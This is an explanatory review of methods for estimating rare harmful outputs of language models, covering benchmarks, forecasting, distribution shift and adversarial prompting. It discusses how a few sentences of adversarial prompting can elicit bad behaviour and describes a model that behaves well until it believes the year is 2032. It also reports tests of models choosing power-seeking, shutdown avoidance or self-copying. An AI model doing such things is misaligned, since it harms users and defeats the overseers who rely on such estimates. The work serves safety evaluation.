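| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
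|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The normal distribution barely improved on a fixed guess. QLD did better, but its advantage over the fixed guess fell from 32% with one layer to 18% with four. Many more samples improved QLD's results only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limits it. Ordinary activations thus contain some information about the tail, but extrapolating from them leaves an error that collecting more of them can't remove.

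Wu and Hilton computed these scores after transforming each estimate $x$ into $ax^c + b$, because the loss is infinite when an estimate is zero. For each method and prompt distribution, they chose the constants that minimized the loss against the true probabilities. When scoring a token, they fitted the constants using only the other tokens.

The constant $a$ removes any constant bias, such as estimates that are always 100 times too high, and $b$ replaces each zero with a reasonable guess. The results therefore show how well each method separates more probable tokens from less probable ones when it can be calibrated on the true probabilities of many other rare tokens. Model A's developer has no list of rare failures with known rates, so it would have to rely on the raw estimates.

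### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Parulekar and Liu test a method that does not recombine parts of different activations. Adaptive multilevel splitting comes from statistical physics and treats a rare event as a series of fairly common ones. If $s$ is a score that reaches $\tau$ when the event occurs, and the levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = \tau$ lead up to it, then

$$\Pr(s \ge \tau) = \Pr(s \ge L_1) \times \prod_{k=2}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

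If 40% of the points pass each level, 15 levels are enough to reach a probability of about one in a million.

Parulekar and Liu apply this to 2,000 points in the whitened activation space. The score is the target's logit minus the highest of the other logits, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. At each level, the method discards the 60% of points with the lowest scores and replaces them with copies of the remaining points. It then moves every point by a random walk of 900 steps, rejecting any step that would take the score below the current level. Weighted Ensemble, described earlier for fixed prompts, also copies promising candidates, but its candidates are partial answers.

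The random walk requires a prior, a distribution that describes which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu give each whitened coordinate a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. They chose this prior using tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which plain sampling can measure. Matched versions with a normal prior had a median tuning loss 5.12 times higher.

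The prior's tail matters even more for some of the rarer tokens. Parulekar and Liu compared four priors on 12 target tokens, using hexadecimal prompts and the two-layer model.

| Prior for each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1 of 12 |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Normal | 11 of 12 |

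The choice of prior made little difference for English words or Python code. A developer who tested only those prompts could have chosen a normal prior and then been wrong by a factor of a thousand on hexadecimal strings.

Splitting still assumes independence, because this prior treats the whitened coordinates as independent. The remaining failure disappeared under a Student t prior, which lets all the coordinates become extreme together. That is only one token, but it is consistent with the fact that correlations don't determine joint extremes. The random walk can also reach activations that no actual prompt would produce.

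### Scoring the raw estimates

To compare methods without calibration, Parulekar and Liu needed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. With equal weight on rare and less rare events, theirs is

$$p^{\alpha - 2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t - p)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$ it penalizes them equally, and at $\alpha = 2$ the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the penalties are as follows.

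| Estimate | Loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ | Loss at $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Average losses for the raw estimates differ greatly from the calibrated ones:

| Method | $\alpha = 1.5$: one, two, four layers | $\alpha = 2$: one, two, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456; 453; 380 | 312,000; 285,000; 279,000 |
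| ITGIS | 225; 443; 707 | 83,800; 338,000; 538,000 |
| QLD | 67; 54; 47 | 7.9; 2,017; 857 |
| Splitting | 17; 51; 28 | 670; 20,500; 4,547 |

The importance sampling methods, which did best in 2024, do worst here. They often find no prompt that triggers the rarest tokens, and calibration no longer replaces the resulting zeros. At $\alpha = 1.5$, with the value of $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu chose, a zero estimate for a one-in-a-million event has a loss of about 1,065. Part of QLD's improvement may come from a bug that Parulekar and Liu fixed in its published code.

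Splitting does better than QLD when the loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally, though the two are nearly tied on the two-layer model. QLD does better when underestimates are penalized more. Splitting is less biased, but its errors go in both directions, and a few severe underestimates account for most of its average loss at $\alpha = 2$. QLD mostly overestimates, which that loss penalizes lightly. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic outputs might therefore prefer QLD, while someone who has to investigate every alarm might prefer splitting.

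QLD overestimates most for the rarest tokens. In the one-layer model, its loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ averages 14 for tokens with probabilities above about five in ten million, but 139 for those between about one and five in a billion. A constant error by a factor of about 80 would produce the first average, and a factor of about 5,000 would produce the second. QLD probably overestimates because it combines extreme values of $a$ and $b$ that never occur together in a real prompt.

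However, the developer can't count on QLD's errors to be overestimates. On hexadecimal prompts with the two-layer model, its average loss at $\alpha = 2$ was about 14,600. No overestimate in this benchmark can produce a loss above 20 at that setting, so QLD must have severely underestimated the probability of at least one token.

Splitting's advantage is also concentrated among the rarest tokens. For tokens with probabilities above about five in ten million, a range that includes Model A's target, QLD had lower loss than splitting at $\alpha = 1.5$ on the two- and four-layer models. Splitting also took 300–400 times as long per token.

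Both methods make large errors. At $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting has an average loss of 17 on the one-layer model, the same as a method that is wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token. A fixed guess of one in ten million would have a loss of at most 16.2 on any token, because every true probability in the benchmark is within a factor of 100 of it. Its average loss would therefore be lower than that of any of the four methods on any of the three models. Parulekar and Liu do not include a fixed guess in their comparison. Choosing this guess requires knowing the benchmark's range, and it gives every token the same probability, so the methods may still be useful for ranking tokens. Model A's developer doesn't know the range in advance and so couldn't choose such a guess, but still can't treat the methods' estimates as accurate to within a factor of ten.

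Repeating a run would not reveal that an estimate was wrong, because the methods often produced similar wrong estimates each time. Parulekar and Liu ran each method five times on 264 targets and found that variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### Estimating a probability without samples

Extrapolation can be much more accurate when a network's structure is known. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the benchmark.) Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The network is untrained, with random weights, and its inputs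 follow a normal distribution.

Their method, cumulant propagation, calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer without running any input through the network. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how a distribution departs from normal.

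The calculation starts from the known distribution of inputs. When a layer multiplies activations with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ by a weight matrix $W$, the results have

$$\mu' = W\mu, \qquad \Sigma' = W\Sigma W^{\top}.$$

This step is exact. For the function that follows, the method starts from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances, calculates how the function changes that distribution, and corrects the result using the higher-order cumulants it tracks. It repeats both steps until it reaches the output.

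Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives smaller errors in wide networks. In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10–100 times as efficient. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeds 3. They used networks with four hidden layers and tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. The relative error was below 30% for probabilities near two in a million, which are far too low to measure with that many samples. The method still outperformed every alternative they tried at probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

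This success doesn't carry over directly to Model A. Activations in a wide random network are close to normal, and the departures from normality are mostly of low order. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular higher-order departures can become much more important in a trained network. An estimate based on means, covariances and a few corrections would then miss these departures. The poor results of the normal distribution in Wu and Hilton's trained models are consistent with this.

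ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how much known structure can help. Suppose an event requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the event's probability at $10^{-18}$, while plain sampling would need roughly $10^{18}$. But those samples could not show that the conditions are independent, which has to be established by understanding how the model works.

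For trained networks, ARC proposes giving the method "advice" about which higher-order departures to track and updating that advice at every training step. Another proposal is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, though ARC doubts this would work exactly as stated.

If such a method worked, developers could train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a catastrophe that had never occurred in training. As a first test of training on sample-free estimates, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one. This approach worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees hold only for random networks.

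### From single tokens to whole answers

In the benchmark, the event corresponds to a region of a 512-dimensional space in a single layer, and QLD and splitting both work within that space. An answer may contain hundreds of tokens, each affecting the next, and a judge then has to interpret it. Nobody has identified a comparable region for endorsements of mass killing.

The words in real prompts also depend on one another, which ITGIS can't handle in its current form. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate model to generate realistic prompts and adapting some of the methods to them.

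The estimates would also be hard to check. The benchmark's reference values took 4.3 billion runs per setting, which was feasible because the models were tiny and produced only one token. A comparable check on a frontier model would take an enormous amount of computation, because the model writes whole answers and a judge must assess each one. Cumulant propagation is also less suited to models with many layers, because its error, unlike that of sampling, grows with depth.

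Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. On the four-layer model, the average loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ is about what it would be if every estimate were off by a factor of 250. Suppose Model A's developer could apply splitting to whole answers and got an estimate of one in ten million. If that estimate were too low by the same factor, the true rate would be 25 in a million, far above the target.

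## Carrying an estimate over to new prompts and changed use

An estimate of rare harm applies to the prompts used to produce it, whether those are a list of test requests or random draws from a distribution. Model A's users will send prompts that nobody tested, and what they ask for will change over time. The developer therefore needs a way to use the risk on tested prompts to estimate the risk on untested ones.

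### Rewording a request

The same request can carry very different risks depending on its wording. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, and used importance sampling to estimate the query risk of each version. The paraphrases contained no jailbreaks and generally kept the meaning, but the estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude. The table shows two of the requests, each with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate for that model.

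| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| The same | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| The same | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| The same | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

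An estimate of 5 in a trillion is too low to check, but the high estimates are easier to trust. In the plain-sampling check described earlier, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 31% of the riskiest paraphrases, compared with 5% of the originals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 64% and 17%.

Each row compares the original wording with the riskiest of 25 paraphrases, so the table shows how widely risk varies between wordings, not that rewording a request usually makes it riskier. Even if the original were no different from the paraphrases, one of them would have the highest risk 25 times out of 26. Some paraphrases also change the request slightly. Phi-4's riskiest paraphrase asks for ways to "belittle" someone, which is blunter than asking how to make them feel inferior.

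This variation is a problem for any score averaged over prompts. Suppose that 24 of Phi-4's 25 paraphrases had a risk of 5 in a trillion and the other had a risk of 1.5 in 1,000. The average risk would be 6 in 100,000, or 12 million times the risk of a typical wording. If risk rises tenfold with each standard deviation of a persona score, the risky paraphrase would score 8.5 standard deviations above the others but raise the average score by only 0.34 standard deviations. A developer who looked only at the average score would conclude that the risk was about twice that of a typical wording.

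Scoring each wording separately would help only if the score identified the risky wordings. In Li and colleagues' experiments with fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between persona score and harm across paraphrases was only 0.15–0.24.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

If a few prompts account for most of the risk, the developer needs to know how risky the worst prompts in a large deployment will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a much smaller test set, which they assume comes from the same distribution as the deployment prompts.

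They begin with the query risk $Q(c)$ of each test prompt, which they call its elicitation probability, and transform it:

$$\psi(c) = -\log\big(-\log Q(c)\big).$$

A query risk of one in a million becomes −2.63, and a risk of 10% becomes −0.83. The transformed value grows without limit as the risk approaches 100%, so a forecast cannot correspond to a risk above 100%.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a transformed risk above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues take the ten riskiest test prompts and fit a straight line,

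$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is $\psi = -(\log n + b)/a$. The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign on $b$. Reversing the transformation turns this level into a query risk.

For example, suppose a developer measures the query risk of 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has a risk of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least one in 10,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight line implies that it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in $n$.

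| One prompt in | Exponent | Query risk of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. One type, the Gumbel distribution, has an exponential tail, which makes $\log S$ a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error typically falls as a power of the amount of optimisation. Keeping the worst of $n$ prompts is also a kind of optimisation. This argument is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that the line continues.

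The researchers forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest query risk among $n$ prompts. In the example, the forecast for a million prompts is 6.5%.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts with a query risk above some threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it is about one in 2.6 million.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once, or $1 - \prod_i (1 - Q(c_i))$. For a million prompts, it is about 74%.

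Aggregate risk is the closest of these to the claim about Model A, because it depends on the average query risk. In the example, the average is about 1.3 in a million, slightly above Model A's target. The riskiest 0.1% of prompts account for over 90% of that average. A test set of 1,000 prompts contains only about one of them, so its average would usually be several times too low.

### How well the forecasts did

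In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. To save compute, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, or of a keyword within it, instead of sampling and judging whole answers. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries. The table gives their average errors as multiplicative factors.

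| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, 10,000–90,000 queries | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, 10,000–500,000 queries | 19 | 330 |

The log-normal method fits a normal curve to the transformed risks of all the test queries, so ordinary queries determine most of the fit even though the forecast concerns extreme ones. A normal tail also falls at an increasing rate, while the straight line implies a constant rate. The log-normal forecast of worst-query risk was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

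The gap is so large for behaviour frequency because, where the tail is steep, a small error in the risk becomes a large error in how many prompts exceed a threshold. In the earlier example, a normal curve through the first two rows gives the one-in-a-million prompt a risk of 2.2% instead of 6.5%. If the straight line is right, that is too low by a factor of three. But the curve also puts the share of prompts with a risk above 10% at one in 170 million instead of one in 2.6 million, which is too low by a factor of 65.

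The straight line also makes some very large errors. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Adding test queries improved the straight line's forecasts much more than the log-normal's, probably because the ten riskiest of 1,000 queries lie further into the tail than the ten riskiest of 100.

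In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, whereas the highest risk in the test set, used as a forecast, was off by a factor of three. The risks in this experiment were far higher than Model A's target because the researchers drew only 100 to 500 answers per query.

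In another experiment, closer to everyday use, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives an assistant, for fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how often a system prompt would make the model prefer the misaligned option, using only test sets in which no prompt did. The straight-line forecast was wrong by a factor of 11 on average and the log-normal forecast by a factor of over 12,000. Choosing an option on a questionnaire is still very different from endorsing violence in a conversation.

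The researchers tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. With 1,000 test prompts, Model A's developer would have to extrapolate by a factor of 10,000 to cover one day's ten million answers, and by 3.7 million to cover a year. The developer would also need accurate query risks for the ten riskiest prompts, and on everyday prompts even those risks may be too low to measure.

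The method would fail if dangerous prompts formed a separate group from ordinary ones. If one prompt in 100,000 contained a cue that set off harmful behaviour, a test set of 1,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of containing none with the cue. The ten riskiest test prompts would then all be ordinary ones, and the line fitted to them would not reflect the cue's effect.

### The chance that one of many prompts is bad

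By the earlier formula, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent prompts has a query risk above the threshold $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$, where $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a query risk of at most $\tau$. If one prompt in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, this chance is 9.5% for 10,000 prompts and 63% for 100,000. To keep this chance below 5% for a million prompts, at most one prompt in about 19 million may exceed the threshold.

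Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 paraphrases. They randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set, estimated $F$ from the evaluation set, and found that the formula reliably predicted the worst risks in the deployment set.

This test is easier than it appears because paraphrases of the same request fall on both sides of the split. On average, 7.5 of a request's 25 paraphrases go into the evaluation set. The chance that none do is about one in 7,500, so almost certainly every request in the deployment set also appeared in the evaluation set in other words. The test therefore shows that estimates carry over to new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. To test whether they carry over to new requests, the researchers would have to keep all paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split.

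The evaluation set was also nearly half the size of the deployment set, so the test required little extrapolation. Both sets of risk estimates came from importance sampling, so if the proposal model rarely produced some kind of harm, both would miss it and still agree.

The formula is least informative when no test prompt exceeds the threshold. The estimate of $F(\tau)$ is then 1, so the predicted chance of a bad prompt is zero for any $n$. But by the rule of three, 2,318 independent test prompts without a bad one are compatible with up to 0.13% of prompts being bad. At that rate, a deployment of 5,407 prompts would have a 99.9% chance of containing at least one. The developer can report that upper limit or use an extrapolation such as the straight line, which requires assumptions about the tail.

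Angell and colleagues used harmful requests because they needed harm to be common enough to check. They suggest that future work build a model of ordinary users and estimate how often harm occurs on its prompts. That estimate would be much closer to what Model A's developer needs.

### When the mix of prompts changes

So far, new prompts have come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose instead that use changes from a distribution $D$ to another distribution $D'$, while the model, the sampling method and the judge stay the same. If no prompt becomes more than $R$ times as likely, then

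$$p' = \sum_c D'(c)\,Q(c) \;\le\; R\sum_c D(c)\,Q(c) = R\,p,$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the tail probabilities before and after the change. The tail probability grows at most $R$-fold, whichever prompts carry the risk.

Suppose the developer has shown that Model A endorses mass killing in at most one in ten million answers. A publisher then builds a history tutor on it, and questions about war rise from 2% of prompts to 20%. If the mix of questions within each topic stays the same, no prompt becomes more than ten times as likely, so the new tail probability is at most one in a million, which still just meets Model A's target.

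The limit is reached only if all the risk lies in questions about war. If half the risk did, the tail probability would rise 5.4-fold. A developer who knew the risk for each topic could calculate the new average directly, but the bound doesn't require knowing those risks.

The condition must hold for every prompt, and new uses often bring prompts that never occurred before. If a share $\delta$ of the new prompts falls outside the condition, the bound becomes $Rp + \delta$, because in the worst case the model answers all of those prompts harmfully. With $R = 5$ and the same starting bound, $\delta$ could be at most one in two million. It is unlikely that anyone could confirm so small a share from usage logs. Even a new system prompt can break the condition, because it changes the model's full input in every conversation, even when users type the same things.

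The developer can prepare for changes by testing on a mixture of foreseeable uses. If ten uses each make up a tenth of the test prompts, switching entirely to one of them makes any prompt at most ten times as likely, so a bound of one in ten million on the mixture guarantees a bound of one in a million for each use. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest query risks during deployment and updating the forecast, which would reveal gradual changes but not prevent the first failures after a sudden one.

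### Users who look for harmful prompts

The bound is useless against people who deliberately choose harmful prompts. Suppose one everyday prompt in ten million has a query risk of 50% and the rest have none. The tail probability is then one in 20 million. If someone posts that prompt online and copies come to make up one in every 1,000 prompts, it becomes 10,000 times as likely. The tail probability rises to one in 2,000, which is 500 times Model A's target.

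Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions such a prompt always exists. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Safety training makes the weight $\alpha$ small but, by assumption, not zero. A prompt changes the balance. After reading text $s$, the odds of the bad component are

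$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

If the prompt consists of sentences that the bad component would be likely to write, each one raises the odds that the model will behave like that component. With enough of them, the model behaves almost entirely like the bad component.

The theorem rates behaviour from −1 to 1. It assumes that the bad component's average rating is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that the components remain distinguishable: each new sentence from the bad component raises the log-odds by more than $\beta$ on average. Then, for any small $\varepsilon$, some prompt brings the whole model's average rating below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

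$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

With $\beta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attacker needs a prompt of four sentences to elicit a bad component with a weight of one in a million, and seven sentences if the weight is one in a trillion. The length depends on the logarithm of the weight, so making the component a million times rarer adds only three sentences.

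Other defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without ruling out an attack. Under additional assumptions, the attack needed to overcome a protective system prompt grows in proportion to the length of that system prompt. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies strengthen the good component, so the attacker has to write more. Choosing the best of $n$ answers adds only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the attack.

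Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad component. They prompted the original model with sentences sampled from the copy. The original's behaviour turned negative after about three sentences, as their fitted curve predicted, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours they tested, disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, are much milder than endorsing mass killing.

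The main objection is that the theorem assumes a component that stays bad whatever the prompt, and a real model may not contain one. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but neither part has to stay bad when the prompt changes. If Model A's rare endorsements came from isolated slips in sampling, there might be no persistent component for a prompt to bring out. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that they can't extract the true components, and they leave to future work whether real models decompose this way. Their fine-tuned copy shows that text from a badly behaved model can change another model's behaviour, which is weaker evidence than finding the component itself.

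The theorem also allows prompts to be as long as necessary and covers only the model itself, with fixed weights and nothing added. In practice, a developer can limit prompt length, filter prompts, or alter activations while the model runs. *Mission Impossible* (2024) instead assumes that an attacker can move the model's output towards harm by at most a fixed amount, which might represent a limited computing budget. If the model starts further from harm than that, the attack fails, so stronger safety training can protect it completely against such an attacker.

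Wolf and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the claim about Model A, because that claim concerns the average everyday prompt, and a prompt can exist without anyone sending it. But if the assumptions hold, a very low tail probability in everyday use gives no assurance about what a determined user could obtain.

### Failures that wait for a change

The possibility of such shifts is ARC's main reason for studying probabilities too small to sample. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) says that these probabilities "can go up a lot" when the distribution changes. His example is a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032 and then does something completely different. If one prompt in a billion leads it to believe this today, its tail probability is one in a billion. Once 2032 arrives, nearly every prompt will do so, and the model will fail almost every time.

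Testers could try to trigger the failure early by changing the dates in newspaper articles, but an intelligent model might notice other details that don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising what the testers can't predict, such as the president's name, so that a few of the resulting prompts happen to be convincing. Without having to find those prompts, the testers would use the model's internal structure to estimate the probability of failure over the whole distribution, then train the model to reduce that probability.

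A guarantee would be demanding under the likelihood-ratio bound. If one randomised prompt in a trillion is convincing, then switching to only convincing prompts multiplies their probability by at least a trillion. To guarantee a failure rate below one in a million in 2032, the testers would need a bound of $10^{-18}$ today. ARC aims only to distinguish a model that deliberately waits from a harmless one. It expects the waiting model's failure probability to be much higher, so a rough estimate could be enough.

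An audience member asked Hilton why the probability on an ordinary distribution should represent the probability on an adversarial one. He replied that adversarial training, in which testers search for failures and train against them, also depends on thinking of plausible situations, but he wasn't sure this was a good answer. ARC acknowledges that an estimate on a fixed distribution might have little bearing on what happens in practice. Adding noise to the training prompts would cover more possibilities, but the prompts that led to catastrophic outputs might be unrealistic. And if a model predicts an input that the testers can't produce, their distribution may give that input no probability. ARC wants the estimate to include any information the model has about its future inputs, but it has no method for this yet.
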